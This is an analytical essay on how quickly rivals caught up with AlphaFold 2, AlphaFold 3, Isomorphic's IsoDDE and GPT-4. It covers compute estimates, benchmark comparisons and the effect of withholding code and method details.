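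Observers disagreed about why. The 2021 paper disappointed Outeiral because he found no deep new insight into proteins in it. The ideas were the ones DeepMind had outlined in November, and he credited its success to engineering and computing power. AlQuraishi thought the paper contained enough new ideas for "six or seven solid ML papers", and estimated that universities would have needed at least five or six years to get as far. His estimate is rough, since he had said ten years soon after CASP14 and a friend had said two.

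AlQuraishi wrote that universities would find DeepMind's software engineering the hardest part to imitate. He also pointed to how DeepMind organised the work, with experienced specialists working full-time on a single goal. Its CASP14 abstract listed 18 joint first authors. University groups depend on students and junior researchers who soon leave and need results under their own names. That is a serious handicap for a project whose parts are of little use until they all work together.

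### Seven months with only a talk

DeepMind's talk at the CASP14 conference disappointed people who wanted to build on its work. AlQuraishi complained that the talk gave almost no detail. Outeiral wrote in *CASP14* (2020) that there was certainly not enough information to attempt a similar model.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second at CASP14, attempted one anyway. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they knew about AlphaFold 2 from the conference:

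- It read the raw alignment instead of statistics calculated from it.
- It used attention to relate distant parts of the chain.
- It passed information back and forth between the alignment and the pair table.
- It refined the positions of atoms directly in three dimensions.
- It trained all its parts together, from the sequence to the final coordinates.

The RoseTTAFold team did not have AlphaFold 2's detailed design, measure of error or training techniques, so they tried many combinations. Their first success, a network with two tables, was considerably better than their CASP14 entry. They then added a third track that works on the three-dimensional coordinates while the two tables are still changing, whereas AlphaFold 2 turns to the coordinates only after the Evoformer has finished. The team posted RoseTTAFold in June 2021.

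The TM-score in the table measures how well two whole structures agree, and a perfect match scores 100. The two scores and the compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), for which Anson Ho read the scores off a published graph.

| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average TM-score on CASP14 targets | 90.2 | 80.3 |
| Training hardware | 128 TPU cores for about 11 days | 64 GPUs for 4 weeks |
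| Estimated training compute | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Hardware for one prediction | 5–40 GPUs for hours or days, at CASP14 | 1 GPU for about 10 minutes, after a search of about 1.5 hours |

Ho concludes that a small academic team got "pretty close" to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, which is fair for the overall shape of a protein. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, clearly beat every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold 2, though its developers ran this test after the answers were public. It then came first among the servers in a blind test on 69 newly solved structures, but AlphaFold 2 was not in that test. Its predictions also helped experimenters solve four structures that had resisted earlier attempts, and the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold accurate protein structure prediction accessible to all* (2021) reports that users submitted more than 4,500 proteins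 to its server in the first month.

RoseTTAFold was less accurate in the fine detail that had made AlphaFold 2 remarkable, so "pretty close" is too generous. Even the predictions in which RoseTTAFold was confident had an average error of 2.6 Å on CASP14 targets, while AlphaFold 2's median error on all of them was 0.96 Å. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because DeepMind's leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, but RoseTTAFold did not end AlphaFold 2's lead.

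Baek and colleagues suggested that limited hardware might explain the shortfall, since memory restricted the size of the networks they could try. They also mentioned possible differences in design and DeepMind's heavy use of computing for each prediction. DeepMind later found that skipping the averaging over repeated runs made predictions eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

Baker's team did not use much less computing than DeepMind for training, either. Epoch AI's estimate for RoseTTAFold seems to leave out the faster circuits that the team's GPUs have for neural networks. If the team used them, the total could be about four times higher, and more than AlphaFold 2's. Comparing the computing used in all of development would require knowing how many failed experiments each team ran. But the figures for the final training runs suggest that missing details of the method held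 Baker's team back more than a lack of chips did.

Outeiral mentions two other efforts, one led by Georgy Derevyanko and one by people at EleutherAI, the collective that had tried to replicate GPT-3. According to Outeiral, Derevyanko had worked out the main elements of the design soon after the conference, but neither effort is known to have produced a system as good as RoseTTAFold.

### After the release

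DeepMind published its paper on the same day as Baker's team and released the code and weights. It had planned the release well beforehand, according to AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper, although some people took it for a response to RoseTTAFold. Outeiral reports that the manuscript of 11 May already promised the code. A week after the paper came out, DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms, which meant that many biologists did not have to run the program.

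The release did not include the training code or the full training data. Anyone could use AlphaFold 2, but nobody outside DeepMind could easily train a new version for a different task. To make that possible, OpenFold's developers, including AlQuraishi, copied the published design exactly, rebuilt the training data and trained the network from scratch. OpenFold was as accurate as AlphaFold 2 on nearly 200 recent structures and ran three to five times faster on most proteins.

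Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Baker's team had used about 43,000 to train RoseTTAFold, on different chips. With the published method, OpenFold's team reached a higher accuracy using a similar amount of computing. OpenFold reached about 95% of its final accuracy in only 2,500 GPU-hours.

OpenFold had another advantage, because much of its training data came from AlphaFold 2. Its developers used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for about 270,000 alignments, then trained OpenFold on those predictions together with experimental structures. OpenFold was a successful replication, but it is therefore weak evidence of whether its developers could have matched AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind's help. It was also slow to arrive, as the network was still in training during much of the next CASP round, in 2022, and the journal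 article followed in May 2024.

DeepMind did not compete in that round, CASP15, but it published a set of AlphaFold 2 predictions for comparison. Most of the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2 itself, either giving it better alignments or having it generate many more predictions and choosing the best. Some improved on the standard version, particularly for complexes of several proteins, but they did so with DeepMind's system rather than one of their own. Some developers tried other designs. OmegaFold, for example, does not use alignments, but *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026) describes it as generally less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

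| Event | Date | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A rival comes close, using hints from the talk | June 2021 | 6–7 |
| Anyone can run AlphaFold 2 | July 2021 | 7.5 |
| OpenFold equals AlphaFold 2, using its published method and predictions | 2022 | About 2 years at most |
| A rival matches AlphaFold 2 without the paper, code or predictions | None known | – |

All these figures would be longer if one counted from the summer of 2020, when AlphaFold 2 made its CASP14 predictions.

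The release ended DeepMind's exclusive use of the technology before any rival had matched it, and it removed most of the reason to try. A university group that spent years reaching the same accuracy by another route would have had little new to offer biologists, and AlQuraishi had warned in 2020 that such work is hard to publish once somebody has solved the problem. The lack of an independent match after July 2021 is therefore weak evidence that matching AlphaFold 2 was difficult. DeepMind at first withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, which left rivals with more reason to try to match it.

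If DeepMind had published nothing more, Baker's team might still have closed the remaining gap within another year or two, since the team was improving quickly and had several ideas left to test. This is compatible with AlQuraishi's estimate of five or six years, which was for how long universities would have needed without AlphaFold 2. Baker's team had seen the result and knew five of the main ideas behind it.

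## AlphaFold 3 and what happened when the code was withheld

DeepMind at first withheld AlphaFold 2's method, then released the paper, code and weights together. On 8 May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of it, announced AlphaFold 3 in a paper. They withheld the code, but the paper described the method in detail, so rivals could start rebuilding the system that day.

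### From single proteins to drugs and DNA

AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of one protein at a time, and a later version, AlphaFold-Multimer, predicted the shape of several proteins together. But many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, and many proteins work by binding to the nucleic acids DNA and RNA. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape that proteins, small molecules and nucleic acids form together.

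AlphaFold 2 built its structures from rigid triangles, one for each amino acid, which doesn't work for a drug that has no amino acids. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe how they replaced the triangles with diffusion, a technique also common in image generators. During training, they moved every atom of a known structure at random:

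noisy position = true position + σ × random shift

The network learns to recover the true positions. If σ is 0.1 Å, it only has to correct the lengths and angles of chemical bonds. If σ is 20 Å, little of the original shape is left, and the network has to place whole parts of the complex. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise a little at a time. Each random start gives a somewhat different answer, so users generate several and keep the one to which the network gives the highest confidence score.

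Because AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, it tended to produce plausible shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, because these show such stretches as long, loose loops.

Other parts became simpler. DeepMind used only four small blocks to process the sequence alignment and replaced the Evoformer with a network that works mainly on the table of pairs. It had found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only slightly. The simpler design probably helped rivals too, since they had fewer special parts to rebuild.

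On 428 complexes of a protein and a small molecule, AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate than conventional docking programs, even though those programs received information from the solved structure. DeepMind's lead was much smaller for ordinary protein complexes. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 in the 2024 round of the field's blind test, and no better once those methods generated very large numbers of predictions.

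### A paper without a program

DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 3's code or weights. It included pseudocode for the whole system in the paper's supplement and opened a free web server for non-commercial use.

Scientists objected within hours. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, co-wrote a protest letter dated 14 May. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), he and his co-authors complained that he had repeatedly asked for the code during the review and never got it. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter. Their main complaint was that nobody outside the two companies could check the results. Some also thought *Nature* was making an exception for a large company. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* argued that the work should have appeared as a preprint or a blog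 post until the code was ready.

DeepMind said it had withheld the code to protect the business of Isomorphic Labs, which was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. It considered a web server a fair balance between that protection and access for researchers. It soon relented and promised the code within six months, according to a *Nature* extract in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024. An *Addendum* by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) states that it was inference code, which runs a trained model but cannot train a new one.

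The terms were much stricter than for AlphaFold 2. Anyone could use the code non-commercially, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to fill in a form and wait for approval. The licence also forbids using AlphaFold 3's predictions to train other models. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) cites the November 2024 terms as current. The terms still hinder independent testing. *BioEmu2* (2026), for example, omits AlphaFold 3 from its comparison of models for licensing reasons.

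### Rebuilding from the description

Two rivals presented their own versions of AlphaFold 3 before DeepMind released its code. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery posted a preprint on Chai-1 in October. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 on 20 November, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). DeepMind had released its code nine days earlier, too late to have helped the group much. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, presented its version, Protenix, in January 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the OpenFold group, which had earlier rebuilt AlphaFold 2, released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. The group released the training data in March 2026.

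Several of these systems are close copies of AlphaFold 3. A programmer has converted the weights of seven published models to run in one adapted version of DeepMind's code (*AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, Hugging Face). This would hardly be possible if their designs differed much from AlphaFold 3's.

*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* compares AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 and finds nearly equal results for proteins bound to each other or to drugs. The differences were within the margin of error, though AlphaFold 3 had a slight edge overall, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. If that counts as a match, DeepMind's lead on these tasks was about six months. But Boltz-1's developers ran the test, and in 2026 *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* still rated AlphaFold 3 above the Boltz models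 for structure prediction.

### Two years behind on antibodies

The early copies were clearly worse at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Antibodies are immune proteins, and many valuable drugs are based on them. Their binding is hard to predict because the alignment contains little information about it. An antibody develops inside one person or animal, so it and its target have no long shared history of matching mutations.

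Researchers score these predictions with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.23 is acceptable, and one above 0.80 is high quality. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson, 2026) tested the programs on 110 complexes, generating 200 predictions for each and scoring the one that each program ranked first. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.37, while Chai-1 and Boltz-1 averaged about 0.14.

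The gap between AlphaFold 3 and its rivals lasted long after DeepMind released the code. *Boltz-2*, from June 2025, reports that the Boltz-2 model narrowed the gap but did not close it. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium said OpenFold3 was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks, but named antibodies as a major priority for improvement.

Then three models caught up within a few months. The best comparison, *Beyond AlphaFold 3* (Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues, 2026), tested them on 200 antibody complexes with the same inputs and number of predictions.

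| Model | First public version | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | – | 53.5% |
| Protenix-v2 | April 2026 | 23 | 60.5% |
| ESMFold2 | June 2026 | 25 | 54.0% |
| OpenDDE | July 2026 | 26 | 64.0% |

OpenDDE's advantage over AlphaFold 3 is unlikely to be luck, but Protenix-v2's is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance. *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports a test by Tamarind Bio, which offers the new models to its customers. On the complexes that Fromm and colleagues had used, Protenix-v2 came out slightly behind AlphaFold 3, while the other two came out ahead. When Ramon and colleagues paired antibodies with the wrong targets or changed the amino acids where the two meet, OpenDDE's confidence scores often stayed high, which makes it less useful for deciding whether an antibody binds at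 all.

The new models, like AlphaFold 3, all trained only on experimental structures from before October 2021, so newer experiments don't explain their better results. More computing is a likelier reason, at least for OpenDDE. It keeps most of AlphaFold 3's design but makes the table of pairs three times as detailed, so that part of the network takes about nine times as much computation to run (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*). Training took 414,000 GPU-hours, about eight times as many as OpenFold needed to rebuild AlphaFold 2. At the same assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $830,000. Hua and colleagues also found that, across six models, accuracy on antibodies tends to rise with the amount of training, though the models differ in other ways too.

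AlphaFold 3's lead was therefore about six months on some tasks and about two years on antibodies. Missing code explains little of the two-year lead, since rivals had the inference code for 17 of the 23 months before Protenix-v2. The ban on training with AlphaFold 3's predictions may have slowed them more. OpenFold's developers had trained their copy of AlphaFold 2 partly on AlphaFold 2's output, but OpenDDE's developers had to use predictions from other sources, including the older AlphaFold models. That restriction also makes OpenDDE's success better evidence that rivals could match AlphaFold 3 without its output.

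### Isomorphic's engine

Isomorphic Labs went further in February 2026 and published results without describing the method. Its system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), predicts both structures and binding affinity, which is how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Affinity matters because a compound that fits the protein but binds weakly is of little use as a drug.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest drug complexes in the public benchmark Runs N' Poses, which are unlike anything in the training data. On 334 antibody complexes, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. By these figures, AlphaFold 3 produced nearly nine times as many as Boltz-2. The company also reported that IsoDDE estimated binding affinity better than physics-based simulations,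 which are slow and need an experimental structure to start from.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is helping to build OpenFold3, called IsoDDE an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The results on unfamiliar drugs impressed him most and suggested to him that Isomorphic had done something new, but he added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's 27-page report contains few clues to the method, and its president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal it.

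Outsiders cannot run IsoDDE, so they cannot verify its scores. They can only test their own models on the same benchmarks and compare results. The scores are weaker evidence than AlphaFold 2's result at CASP14, because the answers to the Runs N' Poses benchmark were already public.

It is also unclear how much private data contributed to IsoDDE. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to form partnerships that might give it access to drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was still making large gains with public data. If Corso is right, rivals should be able to catch up without such partnerships.

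Two groups say they have matched IsoDDE on some of its tasks. The day after the announcement, Deep Origin (2026), a competing company, said that IsoDDE had matched the results in docking, or placing drugs on proteins, that Deep Origin had presented the previous August. If that is right, IsoDDE never had a lead in docking, but this is a competitor's account of its own product. Five months after Isomorphic's report, Hua and colleagues described OpenDDE as equal to IsoDDE in predicting complexes. However, their own graph of antibody results shows OpenDDE somewhat below IsoDDE, and they don't claim that it equals IsoDDE in docking drugs or estimating affinity.

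No rival is known to have matched all of IsoDDE in the ten months since its announcement. That is too soon to call the lead a long one, but IsoDDE is a better test of the effect of secrecy than AlphaFold 3, because rivals have neither a description nor a program to copy. They also have a strong reason to try, since Isomorphic's agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson could be worth billions of pounds.

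### Where the AlphaFold team went

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the past year, and nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed him. Others went to Isomorphic Labs or to work on Gemini, Google's main language model.

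Researchers in the field were fairly calm about the break-up of the AlphaFold team. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, doubted that it would do much harm "because other people are now doing it, too". Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School said that she would have done the same with a finished project. Their view fits the antibody results, in which two freely available models now beat AlphaFold 3, but it fits IsoDDE less well because outside groups cannot continue work they have never seen.

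People who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, know-how that their papers do not convey. A former team member might remember which designs failed, or which early signs mean that a training run will go wrong. This could save a rival months of experiments, even if the person never disclosed a trade secret.

There is little sign so far that rivals caught up with AlphaFold 3 by hiring people from DeepMind. Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix all appeared more than a year before Jumper left. Anthropic does have a product for biologists, Claude Science, but Jumper and Adler had already switched to a group improving Google's coding models, so Anthropic may have hired them for something other than proteins. The clearest transfer of people was to Isomorphic Labs, which has the same parent company as DeepMind and had helped to develop AlphaFold 3. OpenDDE's developers thanked the AlphaFold, Protenix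 and OpenFold teams for releasing their code and, in some cases, training data, which they could get without hiring anyone.

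## GPT-4 and the year in which no rival equalled it

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It had published GPT-3's design and training settings, but for GPT-4 it provided little more than test scores and a paid service. Rivals had a strong reason to catch up, because OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had become enormously popular since its launch in November 2022, but they took about a year to match GPT-4.

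### Epoch's measurement

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it measured how long each leading model had held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at 98 days. The median lead since GPT-4, over 17 leading models up to June 2026, was about seven weeks.

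No single benchmark could cover such a long period, because models eventually get nearly everything right on the older tests. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology*, comes from educational testing and allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of each model (*C*) and the difficulty of each benchmark (*D*) on the same scale:

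expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

The number α sets how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 125 and an α of 0.2, a model with a capability of 125 would score 50%, one at 120 would score 27% and one at 130 would score 73%. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* mentions that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and argues that a single number hides differences between several kinds of ability.

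Epoch counts a model's time in first place as over when a better model appears, even one from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to OpenAI's o1. Here, a lead ends only when a rival catches up. The table shows when that happened for the six models that stayed on top longest, based on Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Model | Released | Score | Days at the top | First rival with at least the same score | Days until then |
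|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.0 | 58 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 | o1-mini | 84 |

GPT-4's lead is still the longest, at about twice the length of the next one, compared with 3.6 times by Epoch's own count. Rivals have caught up faster since 2023, though the seven-week median overstates how much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that each new leading model now improves on the previous one by less, which also shortens the time each stays ahead.

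The end date of the 352-day period is uncertain. Epoch ranks models by its best estimate, and Opus scored only about one point more than GPT-4, 126.9 against 125.8. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, which range from 124–132 for Opus and 121–133 for GPT-4. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so the order could change.

GPT-4's lead over the other models of 2023 is more secure, but not by much. The best of them was Anthropic's Claude Instant at 120.9, followed by Claude 2 at 119.4. That order is odd, since Anthropic sold Claude Instant as the smaller and cheaper of the two, and it suggests how noisy the early scores are. GPT-4 dropped to 121.7 in the version OpenAI released in June 2023.

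The index doesn't score models from before 2023. Epoch thinks it unlikely that any of them led for as long as GPT-4, but GPT-3 probably led for longer, because 15 months passed between its paper and the first announcement of a comparable rival.

### Other dates for the end of the lead

Google was the first to say it had beaten GPT-4. On 6 December 2023 it announced Gemini Ultra and reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini's score came from a procedure that sampled 32 answers to each question and usually took the most common one, while GPT-4's came from a simpler method. When both models were tested the same way, Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% with the 32-answer procedure and trailed by 83.7% to 86.4% with the simpler method. The public could not use Gemini Ultra until February 2024, and Epoch's index has no score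 for it.

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In late January 2024, Google's chatbot Bard, running a smaller Gemini model, moved above the original GPT-4. Bard could search the web and GPT-4 could not, so the comparison is a little unfair. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo stayed in first place until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in late March.

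The programmer Simon Willison, who followed these releases closely, wrote in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (8 March 2024) that GPT-4 had been the undisputed leader only four weeks earlier. Four companies had since released models near or above its level: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. People he knew who evaluated models closely rated Opus as the first that was clearly better than GPT-4. He did not include Gemini Ultra, which suggests that Google's December claim had not convinced people who used these models every day.

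| Test | Rival | Date | Months after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own benchmark results | Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, against the original GPT-4 | Bard with Gemini Pro | Late January 2024 | 10 |
| Epoch's index | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 11.5 |
| Willison's judgement | Claude 3 Opus | Early March 2024 | 12 |
| Chatbot Arena, against the newest GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Late March 2024 | 12.5 |

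Epoch's date for Opus comes from the model's version number. Anthropic announced the model on 4 March, four days later. Gemini 1.5 could have ended the lead slightly earlier. Epoch has no score for the version Google announced on 15 February, but the May 2024 version scored 127.1, more than GPT-4. Neither point changes the length of the lead much. It lasted between 9 and 12.5 months, or about a year counting only models that people could use.

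### Computing power

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of the largest models, and its index data add estimates for smaller ones.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 100% | 125.8 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 | 19% | 119.4 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 0.8 | 4% | 113.2 |
| Falcon-180B (Abu Dhabi) | September 2023 | 3.8 | 18% | 111.4 |
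| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 10 | 48% | – |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 50 | 240% | – |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 11 | 52% | 120.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 16 | 76% | 126.9 |

For eight months after GPT-4 came out, the rivals in the table had used less than a fifth of its training compute. Google's PaLM 2, from May 2023, probably used more. CNBC reported that it had 340 billion weights and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total would be

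6 × (3.4 × 10¹¹) × (3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a third of GPT-4's. The first rival known to have used more than GPT-4 was Gemini Ultra, which was also the first with a serious claim to equal it. That is what one would expect if computing power was the main obstacle.

The compute figure for Claude 3 Opus can't support this argument, because Epoch inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, and using it to explain those scores would be circular. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

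Differences in computing power also don't explain some of the results. Falcon-180B used almost as much compute as Claude 2 but scored eight points lower, and even below Llama 2, which had used about a fifth as much as Falcon. In March 2024, Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, yet Willison counted the model as a contender. So a developer in 2024 could get close to GPT-4 with less than half the compute OpenAI had used in 2022. By contrast, Google used more than twice as much compute as OpenAI to train Gemini Ultra, which was roughly as good as GPT-4.

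### What OpenAI kept secret

In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, and the hardware, compute, data and method used to train it, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that after learning to predict text the model was trained further using human ratings of its answers. OpenAI also said it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

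Some of the missing details came out within four months, if a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis in July 2023 was right. It described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few process each token. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion weights but used only about 280 billion of them at a time, and OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens using 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but the numbers are consistent with each other. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about a third of the maximum, so 95 days gives

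25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × ⅓ × (8.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Multiplying six operations by 280 billion weights and 13 trillion tokens gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The agreement does not prove the report right, since both sets of figures come from the same source.

The idea of a mixture of experts was already public, as Google had described a large language model of this kind, GLaM, in December 2021. Any advantage in OpenAI's methods more likely lay in details that a general description leaves out, such as the choice of training text or the engineering needed to keep 25,000 GPUs working together for three months.

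### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure such advantages across the industry. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε

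Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and *c* is its training compute. The term δ is the same for all models from the same period and measures progress that the whole field shares. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer and measures that developer's "secret sauce". The term ε is what is left over for the individual model.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. They also convert the other terms into compute, with an effect of size ν equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). The shared progress between the first period and the last comes to 0.69, equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute. Almost all of that gain came between the first and second of their three periods, roughly when GPT-4 was in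 the lead, which helps to explain how Inflection could use less compute.

To find out what drives the best models' performance, they compared the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The table shows how much each term contributed to the rise in the log-odds, the left side of the equation.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
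|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between the developers | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

Using this kind of calculation, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, with figures of 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Methods matter much more for smaller models. The two most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, each needed about one-sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

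The frontier result depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The figure in Epoch's 2026 data is 3.8 × 10²⁶, less than a tenth of that. With Epoch's figure and the same β, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that outside source, and compute was still the largest factor.

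The study is much less informative about GPT-4. Its frontier comparison starts from Llama 2, which Epoch's index places more than 12 points below GPT-4, so it does not cover the lead that needs explaining. The estimate for OpenAI is also extremely uncertain. It implies that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the standard error allows for anything from a fifth of their efficiency to more than 500 times it.

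OpenAI is 1.7 times as efficient as Google and 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic according to the coefficients for the full sample. The coefficients for the largest models from major developers put the ratios at 4 and 1.8. These figures are rough, but they fit the estimate that Google used 2.4 times as much compute as OpenAI to reach about the same level. An advantage of this size would be useful, but a rich competitor could make up for it by buying more chips.

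The equation also assumes that a developer's advantage stays the same for two and a half years. If OpenAI had a good method in 2023 that everyone else knew by 2024, most of its effect would end up in ε, mixed with everything else that makes one model better than another. That term accounts for almost half of the variation among the 809 models. The study therefore shows that a company is unlikely to lead for years on secret methods alone, but it doesn't rule out that they helped OpenAI lead for one year.

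### A head start

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting the model. About a year and a half passed between the end of GPT-4's training and the release of Claude 3 Opus. The time between the completion of the two models was shorter, since Anthropic must also have finished Opus some time before releasing it.

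No other company is known to have been training a model as large at that time. The largest earlier model from a rival in Epoch's data is Google's PaLM, from April 2022, which was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-4's total. Google had enough chips to train a much larger model but, as with GPT-3, lacked the conviction that it would be worth the money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. OpenAI had committed to that expense before ChatGPT showed how many people wanted such a product.

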